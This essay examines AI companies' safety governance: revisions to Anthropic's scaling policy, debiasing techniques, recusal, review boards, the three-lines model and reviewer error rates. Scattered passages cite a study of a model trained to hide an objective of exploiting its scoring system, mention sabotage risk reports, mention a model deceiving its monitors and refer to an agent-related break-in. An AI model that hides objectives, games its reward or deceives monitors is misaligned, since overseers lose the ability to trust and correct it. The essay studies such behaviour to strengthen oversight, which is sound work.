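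Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that Chris Painter of METR found the change understandable but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without firm limits gradually accepts more risk. GovAI viewed the change negatively at first but became more positive, partly because it had never thought a pause likely.

In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down, though no threshold required it to. Besides delaying initial training by six weeks, it paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained models can help with research on their successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. The share price rose on the news, according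 to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, so delay does not always cost shareholders money.

The six-week delay is some evidence against the fear that a flexible policy means never slowing down. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost, and people can reasonably disagree about whether six weeks qualifies. A voluntary delay also depends on the company's leader. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he saw no explanation of why Amodei would notice this and then act on it. Committing to a threshold in advance would partly answer that objection, because Amodei would have to say now what evidence would change his mind.

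### Learning or rationalising

A threshold should change when new evidence shows that it is wrong. But people who want a particular result can usually find a respectable reason to change it, and the history of Anthropic's policy includes some hard cases.

In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining in its record of changes that the shorter interval led to rushed work. Anthropic could easily have been learning from experience, and outsiders could check whether the later evaluations were better.

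The change of 14 May 2025 is more doubtful. Anthropic narrowed its next security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated employees, the same month it first applied the standard. It argued that such employees were few and that theft was not the main danger. Karnofsky has since written that protecting against them would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both explanations may be true, but Karnofsky's concerns what the company could manage, not how large the danger was.

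On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, in its new policy, Anthropic dropped that threshold and kept only a more demanding one. It did publish a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised.

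A revision looks more like learning if the reason for it would have been just as good before anyone knew the current model's score. It also helps if the same kind of evidence has sometimes made the rules stricter. The safest procedure is to judge the current model by the old threshold, apply the new one only to later models, and publish the current model's result under both thresholds. People with no stake in the release should approve the change. Anthropic requires its board to approve changes to its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and it keeps the old versions online so anyone can compare them.

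By these standards, the 2026 rewrite partly reflected learning. Karnofsky had argued for it for about a year, so a single awkward test result did not cause it, and the ambiguity of the tests was a real discovery. But much of the case rests on the claim that pausing unilaterally would make the world less safe, which is very hard to check. One commenter on LessWrong pointed out that Amodei, and Karnofsky through his wife, stood to gain from Anthropic's stock market listing. That is a good argument for having someone else assess their reasons, though it does not refute them.

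Ambiguous tests are also a weak reason to remove the consequence altogether. Anthropic could have attached a smaller automatic consequence to a doubtful result, such as a two-week wait or an outside review. Staff would then have had less reason to explain the result away, and the company would still have had to pause and examine it.

### Training and imagined failure

Training teaches people a skill instead of giving them a rule, and one kind has done fairly well in trials. Morewedge and colleagues (2015) had volunteers either play a computer game about common biases, with practice and personal feedback, or watch a video about them. The game reduced the biases by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later, while the video reduced them by about 19% both times. However, the tests resembled the training, so participants may simply have recognised the type of question.

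Sellier and colleagues (2019) dealt with this problem by testing 290 graduate students without telling them. The students solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, in which they could easily overlook the evidence against going ahead. Those who had already played the training game were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option than those due to play it later. The course timetable, rather than random assignment, determined who played first, but it probably had little to do with the students' ability.

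This is encouraging for release decisions, which have a similar structure. But the students had no financial stake in the outcome and were not grieving or afraid. The training addressed confirmation bias, the habit of looking mainly for evidence that supports one's existing views, so it may do little to reduce the influence of financial incentives or emotions.

In a premortem, a technique popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. Mitchell and colleagues (1989) found that people give more reasons for an outcome when they treat it as certain. They did not test whether the reasons were correct, so the study does not show that premortems improve foresight, although people often cite it as proof. Veinott and colleagues (2010) found that students who did a premortem on a plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence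 in it than students who criticised it in other ways. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the team was overconfident. Even with this limited evidence, a premortem is worth trying because it takes less than an hour and lets a worried engineer speak without seeming disloyal, but a team should not treat completing one as a sign that its model is safe.

### Calming down and waiting

Reappraisal means changing how one thinks about a situation in order to feel differently about it. In a meta-analysis of 306 experimental comparisons, Webb and colleagues (2012) found that reappraisal techniques changed people's emotions by about 0.36 standard deviations, more than hiding the emotion did. Reappraisal can also change decisions. When Heilman and colleagues (2010) induced fear or disgust, people who reappraised the feeling took more risk in the balloon game.

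Reappraisal may help an AI evaluator read a test more fairly if she is frightened because of a relative's illness. But if she is frightened because the model deceived its monitors, talking herself out of the fear could lead her to dismiss a warning sign.

A simpler technique is to wait before deciding. Grimm and Mengel (2011) studied a game in which one person proposes how to share some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. When people had to answer at once, they accepted fewer than 20% of low offers. After a delay of about ten minutes, they accepted between 60% and 80%. But Andrade and Ariely (2009) found that people who had made a choice in a similar game while angry tended to repeat it after the anger had passed. A delay is therefore more likely to help if the person has not already announced a decision.

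If a model is doing harm, a delay can let the harm continue. A rule that made an angry engineer wait a day before stopping a test would have been dangerous during the Hugging Face incident. It would be better to let anyone halt a run immediately, whatever their mood, and to require the wait only before a release or a restart.

### When someone should not decide

A furious executive may need to wait only a night before deciding, but a bereaved one will need longer, since the fund managers' results stayed poor for about a year after a parent's death. Few people could take a year's leave or would want to. A bereaved executive could instead take a few weeks off and then return to most of her work, while for some months a deputy makes the final decision on releases or a second person reads the same files. An exhausted engineer on call should hand over at once, which is possible only if the company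 has enough staff. Recusal, or withdrawing from a particular decision, suits a conflict of interest better than a mood because the conflict will not pass within a week.

When someone steps aside, the decision may lose the person who knows the model best, and a deputy who normally reports to her may decide as she would have wanted. The company should therefore name deputies in advance and, where possible, choose people whose careers do not depend on her.

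Some institutions openly let people step aside when they are unfit for duty. American airline rules forbid pilots to fly once they have reported that they are too tired, and forbid the airline to let them. In 1998 Norway's prime minister, Kjell Magne Bondevik, announced that he had depression and took several weeks of leave while a colleague acted in his place. He later won another term. These examples show that people can hand over serious responsibilities without losing their careers, though neither shows that decisions improved.

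No AI company appears to publish a rule of this kind for its safety decisions. Anthropic's policy does not provide for recusal, a deputy or leave for the two people who make the final decision. Its closest provision for insiders requires a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct to go to at least one board member. Companies may have private arrangements, and ordinary sick leave presumably covers everyone, but outsiders cannot learn from either who would decide.

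Such a rule could easily become intrusive or unfair. A company has no good reason to keep a list of who is grieving or seeing a therapist, and employees who expected to lose their authority would hide their difficulties. A manager could also use the rule to remove an inconvenient critic by calling her emotional. Salerno and Peter-Hagene (2015) showed how readily this might happen. In their simulated jury, people became less sure of their verdict when a lone dissenter with a man's name argued angrily, but more sure when the dissenter had a woman's name and made the same angry arguments.

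The person concerned should normally be the one to invoke the rule on stepping aside, without having to say why. For exhaustion, the company could also limit hours worked, which requires nobody to judge a colleague's state of mind. Anyone who steps aside should give up only their vote. Their written objections should stay in the file, and whoever decides should have to answer them on the evidence. The rule should also apply to an executive elated about a launch, whom colleagues are much less likely to call emotional.

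## Review boards

A review board is a standing group that examines proposed decisions and can advise on, delay or stop them. It makes the outcome depend less on any one person's state of mind, whereas a tired or grieving executive who delegates to a deputy still leaves the decision to one person. But a board's members can share a bias, miss important information or lack the authority to act. Review boards at AI companies have a short and mostly discouraging record, and the best evidence that independent boards can work comes from medicine.

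### How AI companies have designed their boards

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2024) lists the main choices a company faces, including who sits on the board, how it decides, whether its decisions are binding and what resources it has. Given the evidence on conflicts of interest, it also matters whether members own shares in the company, whether they see the raw test results and who can overrule them.

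OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises the company's leadership, which appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without waiting for their recommendation. The members work for OpenAI, so they probably own shares in it. Outside experts may also give the group their opinions. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the company draws on the group's recommendations to write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. This record is a useful safeguard because someone can later check whether any of those conditions has occurred.

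The group depends on other people for its evidence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had one Preparedness team do the technical work and report to the group regularly. In August 2026, OpenAI denied that it had disbanded this team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). One person overseeing all three areas may notice a pattern that specialists miss, but if that person is biased, they could influence most of what the group reads.

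OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power than the advisory group because it can require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with California's Attorney General that the committee would belong to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee's chair at the time, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. The advisory group's role seems to have weakened more than the committee's since August 2026, because OpenAI now describes the group's review, but not the committee's, as optional. The promised rewrite of the Preparedness Framework could change this again, but it was not among the posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November.

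At Anthropic, one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, does much of the work of a board. Under the company's policy, the officer proposes changes to the rules, interprets them, approves releases under them and receives reports that someone has broken them. Staff can make these reports anonymously, and can send them to another executive instead. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive over a risk report. Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, are both founders. Each held more than 240 million shares in September 2026, including some stock options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

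The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, by contrast, hold no shares in the company, according to Anthropic (2026). They choose their own successors. Since April 2026 they have received regular briefings and been able to order an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also sends them employees' criticisms of each report, so they can see some of the internal dissent, but only after the chief executive and the officer have decided.

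The Trust's trustees can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, and their only other power is to approve risk reports that rely heavily on comparisons with other developers. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Bilanz's German-language report *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions, which is true only in a limited sense.

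A vacancy can weaken even this power. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the Trust had filled only three of its four seats on 7 October 2026. If the six directors split evenly, the chief executive would break the tie, so he could outvote all three of the Trust's directors with the support of the other two.

The planned stock market listing further limits the Trust's power. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and that with the employees they can overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists its four members in October as a global health executive, the head of a national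 security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. Trustees without a background in AI depend more on the company's explanations. A fifth trustee had left in August to become an Anthropic executive, so trustees may have the same reason as evaluators not to offend the company.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its two members, both directors elected by the Trust: the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. A drug company executive is likely to have relevant experience of how trials are monitored.

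The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* names three internal councils that may approve the company's plan when a model comes close to having a dangerous ability: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Their members are mostly senior staff, who know the models well but work for the company that wants to release them.

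| Body | Who chooses its members | Power over a release | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Recommends | OpenAI's leadership |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Can require safeguards or a halt | Probably the Foundation's full board |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees | Must approve in one special case | Founders and employees together |
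| Google DeepMind's councils | Google | May approve the response to a danger threshold | Google's leadership |

More companies may soon have a board committee of this kind. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 whose terms include one, along with internal controls and an external auditor. Because the accord is voluntary, a company could appoint the chief executive's friends to its committee and still claim to have complied.

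All these powers exist on paper, but Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to find out whether the authority to pause a release would still hold if the company missed a revenue target.

### What happened when boards were tested

Late in 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India. A joint Microsoft and OpenAI Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve such releases, but Microsoft had not asked it first. Daniel Kokotajlo described the episode to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and said the board had approved it afterwards.

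According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's directors learned of the missing approval by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and asked about it. Hagey also reports that Sam Altman told the directors the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documents, she found approval for only one of them.

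The test in India seems to have harmed no one. But the safety board had no technical means to block a release, and nobody was obliged to tell the directors when a team went ahead without the board's approval. A company could fix both problems with software that blocks a model's deployment until the board's approval is on file. This would be inexpensive, and it would work whether a team skipped the review out of ambition, haste or forgetfulness.

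A year later, on 17 November 2023, the directors used their greatest power and dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had both voted against him, left the board.

OpenAI's independent directors had full legal authority to fire Sam Altman as CEO, but they could not make the decision last. They owned no shares in the company, while the employees did and were expecting to sell some at a valuation of about $86 billion. Many employees may also have sincerely believed that the directors were wrong. The directors had given almost no explanation, so employees had little reason to trust their judgement.

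Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified about the dismissal under oath in October 2025, in a lawsuit Elon Musk had brought. He had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He sent it to the independent directors but not to Altman, because he feared Altman would make the discussions disappear. Much of his evidence came from another executive, Mira Murati, and he had not checked all of it with the people involved. He said the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had learned how important first-hand knowledge is.

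A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the directors had acted within their authority when they dismissed Altman, but without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond. It also found that they had dismissed him because of a loss of trust, not concern about product safety. The crisis is therefore weak evidence about how a board would handle a dangerous model. It is better evidence that a board's decision is harder to reverse when the board has investigated properly and can publish its reasons.

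On 26 March 2019, Google announced an eight-member external ethics council and planned four meetings that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned, and Google dissolved the council after nine days, before it had reviewed anything. Because the council could only advise, it offered Google little benefit to offset the controversy.

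Newer boards work in private, so it is hard to tell whether they do better. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that his committee could ask for releases to be delayed, but would not say whether it ever had. OpenAI credited its internal tests for its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, so that decision does not show whether the committee was effective. Outside assessments have mostly graded boards on their formal design. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), for example, grades governance among other areas, and no company scored above a C+ overall. Nobody appears to have compared an AI company's decisions before and after it set up a board.

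### Review boards in universities and medicine

Stanford University has tested a review board for AI research, which Bernstein, Levi and colleagues describe in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). Researchers had to complete the board's process before they could receive certain grants. Each team wrote a statement on how its project could harm society and how it would reduce the danger. The board then approved the statement or asked for more work. In the first year it examined 41 proposals and asked for changes to all six of the large ones and ten of the 35 small ones. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, research plans that left out the people affected, possible misuse and unrepresentative data.

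In a survey, 58% of the researchers felt that the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. That is encouraging, because it means the panel could have an effect without rejecting anything. But the researchers were judging their own improvement, and nobody measured whether the projects became less harmful. They also had little to lose from a few changes to a plan. A company has usually spent a great deal on a model by the time a board sees it, so its staff may resist changes more. Bernstein and colleagues avoided much of that difficulty by reviewing projects before they started, and an AI company could review training runs before they start too.

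University ethics boards for research on people have a longer history, but their decisions are inconsistent. Green and colleagues (2006) sent one low-risk study of medical records and surveys to 43 American hospitals for veterans. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky. Such variation between individual reviewers is called noise. Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed the research on these boards and found many studies of how much they vary but very little on whether they protect the people being studied, which is their main job.

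The most promising model for a review board is the data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians who watch over a clinical trial. While the trial is running, the committee sees how patients on each treatment are doing and can recommend stopping if patients are being harmed. The sponsor, usually a drug company, doesn't see these early results, so it cannot change the trial in response to them.

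The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a famous example of a review board succeeding. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that steadied the heartbeat, expecting them to prevent sudden deaths. The trial's monitoring committee recommended stopping two of the drugs early because more patients were dying on them. In the published results, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The doctors had a reasonable theory and years of professional habit behind them, and it took a controlled comparison, monitored by people with the authority to act, to prove them wrong.

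Committees also set statistical limits in advance, because repeated looks at the data make a false alarm more likely. If a drug has no effect and a committee stops the trial as soon as a test is significant at the usual 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is 5% with one look but about 14% with five. One common rule requires much stronger evidence at early looks than at later ones. With five looks, the required p value is about 0.000005 at the first and 0.04 at the last. The same problem arises when a company makes small changes to a model and repeats a safety test until the model passes.

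These committees also make mistakes. Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials stopped early for apparent benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but were not stopped early. The treatments looked considerably better in the trials that stopped early, partly because a committee is most likely to stop a trial when chance has exaggerated the benefit. Committee members can also lack full independence. Krumholz and colleagues (2007) report that the committee for a large trial of the painkiller Vioxx saw signs of heart problems but let the trial continue. The committee's chair signed a consulting contract with the manufacturer, Merck, two weeks before the trial ended, and his family owned more than $70,000 of Merck shares. The committee may have had sound medical reasons to continue, but the chair's financial interests make that harder to believe.

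An AI company could not copy this arrangement completely, because a drug stays the same throughout a trial, while engineers need to see a model's failures to fix them. The company could still send every result to the board and the release team at the same time, and withhold the scores on a final set of tests from executives until the board had formed its view. It could also bar board members from owning its shares.

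### When groups correct mistakes and when they amplify them

Suppose three reviewers read the file on a dangerous model separately, and each has a probability *q* of letting it through. If their errors are independent and the majority decides, the chance that the board lets it through is:

3*q*² − 2*q*³

| Each reviewer misses | The board misses |
|---|---|
| 16% | 7% |
| 31% | 23% |
| 60% | 65% |

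The first row uses the careful reviewer from the signal detection example, and the second uses the one whose anger or bonus had made her more tolerant of risk. Three tolerant reviewers who vote still miss dangerous models more often than one careful reviewer does. In the last row, the reviewers share a bias so strong that each is usually wrong, and voting makes the result worse. Voting therefore works well against noise but poorly against a bias that everyone has, and it has no effect if the reviewers have copied one another.

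Letting any member stop a release would cut the careful board's misses to 0.4%, but the board would then block about 40% of safe models. People would soon look for ways around such a board.

Board members tend to discuss what they all already know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus had groups of four choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When each member had only some of the facts in that candidate's favour, so that he looked worse to everyone until they combined what they knew, fewer than a quarter did. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind and found that groups with scattered information were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information.

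OpenAI's staff had a similar problem with the agents' message board before the Hugging Face break-in. A review board meeting might not have helped, because the people who had seen the messages might not have brought them up. It would be safer to give members the full file and ask each to report one fact the others may not know.

Discussion can also push people towards an extreme. For *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman asked about 3,000 people to judge cases of corporate wrongdoing, first alone and then in mock juries of six. Discussion usually made juries that initially favoured severe punishment more severe, and those that favoured mild punishment more lenient. Monetary awards tended to rise, and in 27% of juries the award was at least as high as the highest amount any member had chosen alone. Outrage at a company probably drove some of these judgments. A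 release board whose members all lean slightly towards shipping a model could end a meeting strongly in favour without learning anything new.

Some boards try to prevent this by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the proposal whatever she believes. An appointed critic helps less than real disagreement. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that people produced more original ideas when someone sincerely disagreed with them than when someone played devil's advocate. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) asked groups of German employees and managers to make an investment decision. Groups whose members had privately preferred different options looked at the evidence more evenly than groups that agreed from the start, and a devil's advocate only partly made up for the lack of disagreement.

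Sincere dissent can help even when the dissenter is wrong, because it makes the other members look at the evidence again. A company should therefore choose some members who doubt its plans, though it would find them uncomfortable to have and might be tempted to replace them. A fixed term protects these members only if someone other than the company decides whether to renew it. At OpenAI, the company's leadership decides whether to renew the terms of the advisory group's members.

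### Emotion and shared responsibility

A board should protect a decision fairly well against a feeling that only one member has. If a reviewer's father has just died, her colleagues are probably not grieving. The bereaved fund managers changed their portfolios less when they worked in teams. A board offers much less protection against feelings that everyone shares, such as excitement before a launch or fear after a break-in. Moods also spread between people. In *The Ripple Effect* (2002), Barsade placed a trained actor in small groups of students who were dividing bonus money, and the actor's mood influenced how the others felt.

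Having to explain a decision to a review board may improve the decision before the board has reviewed it. Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998), in *Sober Second Thought*, showed some participants a film clip that made them angry, then asked them to judge unrelated cases of negligence. Angrier participants wanted harsher punishments when their answers were anonymous, but anger had much less influence when participants expected to justify their answers. This is some of the most direct evidence that a procedure can weaken the effect of an incidental emotion, although the stakes were imaginary. In a later review, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) found that accountability works best when people know about it beforehand and do not know what their audience wants to hear. Staff at an AI company usually know what the chief executive wants to hear, so a board with no stake in a launch would be a better audience.

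Sharing a decision can also make people behave worse. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) let participants choose between taking $6 and leaving a stranger $1, or taking $5 and giving the stranger $5. Of the people deciding alone, 26% chose the selfish option. When two people decided and the stranger lost out only if both were selfish, 65% chose it. The groups were small, but the difference is large, and a member of a release board is in a position much like that of someone in the pair. She can approve a model while assuming that someone else would have objected if it were dangerous, and the executive who releases it can say that the board approved.

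A review board probably both reduces the influence of one person's emotions and spreads responsibility. Which effect is larger depends a good deal on procedure. If members write and sign their own judgements before they meet, each has to defend a view that others can check later, and a member who changes her mind has to give a reason. The company should also name one person who answers for the final decision, so that nobody can blame the board as a whole.

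## Separation of duties between those who build, test and approve

A review board depends on the evidence other people send it. If the engineers who built a model also test it and summarise the results, even a careful board starts from an account written by people who want the model to succeed. Separation of duties means that different people, with different reporting lines, build, test and approve a system. Public companies and banks have relied on it for decades, but it has sometimes failed because those people still shared a deadline, a budget or a boss.

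### From bookkeeping to bank models

Accountants separate duties mainly to prevent theft. A clerk who both collects customers' payments and records them can pocket a payment and leave it out of the books. If one clerk collects the payments and another records them, the two would have to conspire to steal this way, and either might report the other.

Splitting a job between two people protects less against bias than against theft, unless their incentives also differ. Theft would require them to collude, but two honest people who both want a launch can each read an ambiguous result generously without ever discussing it.

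Bank regulators applied the principle to a problem closer to AI evaluation. Banks use statistical models to estimate things such as how much they could lose on a loan, and the people who build these models can miss their flaws. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge". They said a model should generally be validated by people who did not build it, do not use it and have no stake in whether it passes.

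The regulators replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls for effective challenge by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. But it now bases the quality of validation on how rigorous the review is "rather than on organizational structure". The new guidance is not enforceable and excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use such systems, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

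The new emphasis is partly right, because a separate department that does not understand a model will not find its flaws. But outsiders can check who reports to whom much more easily than they can check how rigorous a review is.

In January 2012, a separate validation group at JPMorgan Chase approved a new way to calculate how much a London trading unit could lose. The unit's reported risk fell by about half. The bank later lost more than $6 billion on the unit's trades. JPMorgan's own investigation, published in 2013, found that the calculation relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. It also found some evidence that the validators, despite having a different manager from the traders, had hurried because the trading unit was pressing them, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook problems.

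### The three-lines model

Many large companies organise these duties according to the three-lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors set out in 2013. Operating teams are the first line and manage the risks their own work creates. Risk and compliance specialists form the second line, setting limits and monitoring the operating teams. Internal audit is the third line. It checks whether everyone else is doing what they claim, and it reports to the board of directors so that executives cannot easily suppress its findings. The institute's 2020 update let companies combine the first two lines but kept internal audit independent.

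Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies the three lines model to AI developers. Researchers and product teams would be the first line, specialists in risk, safety and law would be the second, and an internal audit team would be the third. Schuett expects this structure to help companies find risks that nobody is covering and to give directors a source of information besides management.

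Anthropic uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters were off for conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Someone writing a safety argument could describe the filters accurately without discovering that they didn't cover every conversation. An internal auditor, whose job includes looking for such gaps, would pull a random sample of conversations and check each one for a record that the filter had run. If 1% of conversations were with contractors, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of these.

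Evidence on whether the three lines work comes mostly from banks, and it is mixed. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the model had given banks a "wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had become blurred, and risk and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people making money. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored American banks on the strength and independence of their risk departments, partly by comparing the chief risk officer's pay with the chief executive's. Banks that scored well before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better results during it. That may only be because cautious banks chose to have strong risk departments, but both findings suggest that a second line needs status as well as separation.

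### Who does what at AI companies

The table shows how the two companies divide the work, according to their frameworks and other public statements. The entry for Anthropic's testers comes from the February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a document describing the model and its tests, so the current arrangement may differ.

| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model | Research and engineering teams | Research and engineering teams |
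| Test for dangerous abilities | Frontier Red Team | Research leads under the head of safety |
| Write the safety argument | In-house experts | In-house staff |
| Challenge it | Alignment Stress-Testing team and other colleagues | Safety Advisory Group |
| Approve a release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership |

Both companies separate building from testing, but the builders and testers work for the same chief executive and probably own the same kind of shares. Neither company's framework requires testers to be paid differently from builders or to have their own deadline.

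OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 shows why it matters who sets the deadline. OpenAI's preparedness team was separate from the model's builders, but it did not control the launch date. The Washington Post reported in July that OpenAI had squeezed the team's tests into about a week to meet a date set by the company's leaders. An unnamed source said that staff had been invited to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

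Google DeepMind's technical report on Gemini 1.5 (2024) describes "assurance evaluations" run at important milestones by a group outside the development team. The group kept its test questions secret and gave the developers only general findings, so the developers could not tune the model to those questions, whether deliberately or through many small adjustments. This safeguard does not depend on anyone's good intentions, although the group still worked for Google.

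### Attacking a colleague's conclusions

Some companies also have staff whose job is to find faults in their colleagues' safety work. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, announced the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team in January 2024. The team's task is to show how Anthropic's methods for making models behave well, and its tests of those methods, could fail.

The team has reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model might take on its own initiative. Anthropic (2025) piloted this process with a report on Claude Opus 4. Its policy did not yet require one for that model, so no release depended on the result. The report's main writers largely agreed with both the in-house review and the outside one and saw many ways to improve their work, but did not accept every criticism. Anthropic published the report and both reviews without waiting for everyone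 to agree.

Publishing the disagreement was a good decision. If reviewers and writers must agree on a single text, the reviewers may soften their objections to finish on time, without readers knowing. Anthropic also gave METR, the outside reviewer, an unredacted draft of the in-house review, which would make it harder for managers to tone down criticism that METR had already read. According to METR (2026), Anthropic shared a draft again for its report on Claude Opus 4.6.

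Anthropic gave the stress-testing team, and its technical staff more broadly, access to the passages it had removed from the public version of the Opus 4.6 report. An engineer who knew a redacted claim was wrong could therefore say so, even if she had no formal part in the review.

Colleagues may discount criticism from people who are paid to criticise, as they do with an appointed devil's advocate. But a stress-testing team can run its own experiments and produce new results, which are harder to dismiss than arguments.

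In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditing teams could find a hidden fault in a model. One team at Anthropic trained a model with the concealed objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it. The fourth could only put questions to the model, while the others could also examine its inner workings and training data.

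This is encouraging evidence that separate teams can find a fault if they have enough access. However, the investigators had reason to suspect a fault and nothing to lose by finding it. A team reviewing its employer's most valuable model has something to lose if it finds one.

### What a second reviewer adds

The reviewer described earlier misses 16% of dangerous models and blocks 16% of safe ones. If a company adds a second reviewer who is just as good and lets either of them block a release, any model, dangerous or safe, gets through only if both approve it.

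Let *m* be each reviewer's miss rate and *f* each one's false-alarm rate. Let *s* be the probability that some shared pressure, such as a launch date, leads both to approve the model whatever the evidence. If their errors are otherwise independent:

dangerous models released = *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*²

safe models blocked = (1 − *s*)(1 − (1 − *f*)²)

| Arrangement | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
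|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 16% | 16% |
| One stricter reviewer | 7% | 29% |
| Two reviewers, no shared pressure | 2.5% | 29% |
| Two reviewers, shared pressure in 10% of cases | 12% | 26% |
| Three reviewers, shared pressure in 10% of cases | 10% | 36% |

When the reviewers are not under shared pressure, the second reviewer is very useful because they add information as well as strictness. A single reviewer strict enough to block the same 29% of safe models would still miss 7% of dangerous ones.

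Shared pressure removes most of the benefit, even though it affects only one case in ten. Adding a third reviewer hardly helps, because misses cannot fall below 10% while the pressure remains. With three reviewers, the company would also block more than a third of its safe models. The company would do better to keep two reviewers and remove the pressure, perhaps by giving one of them a manager and a bonus that do not depend on the launch.

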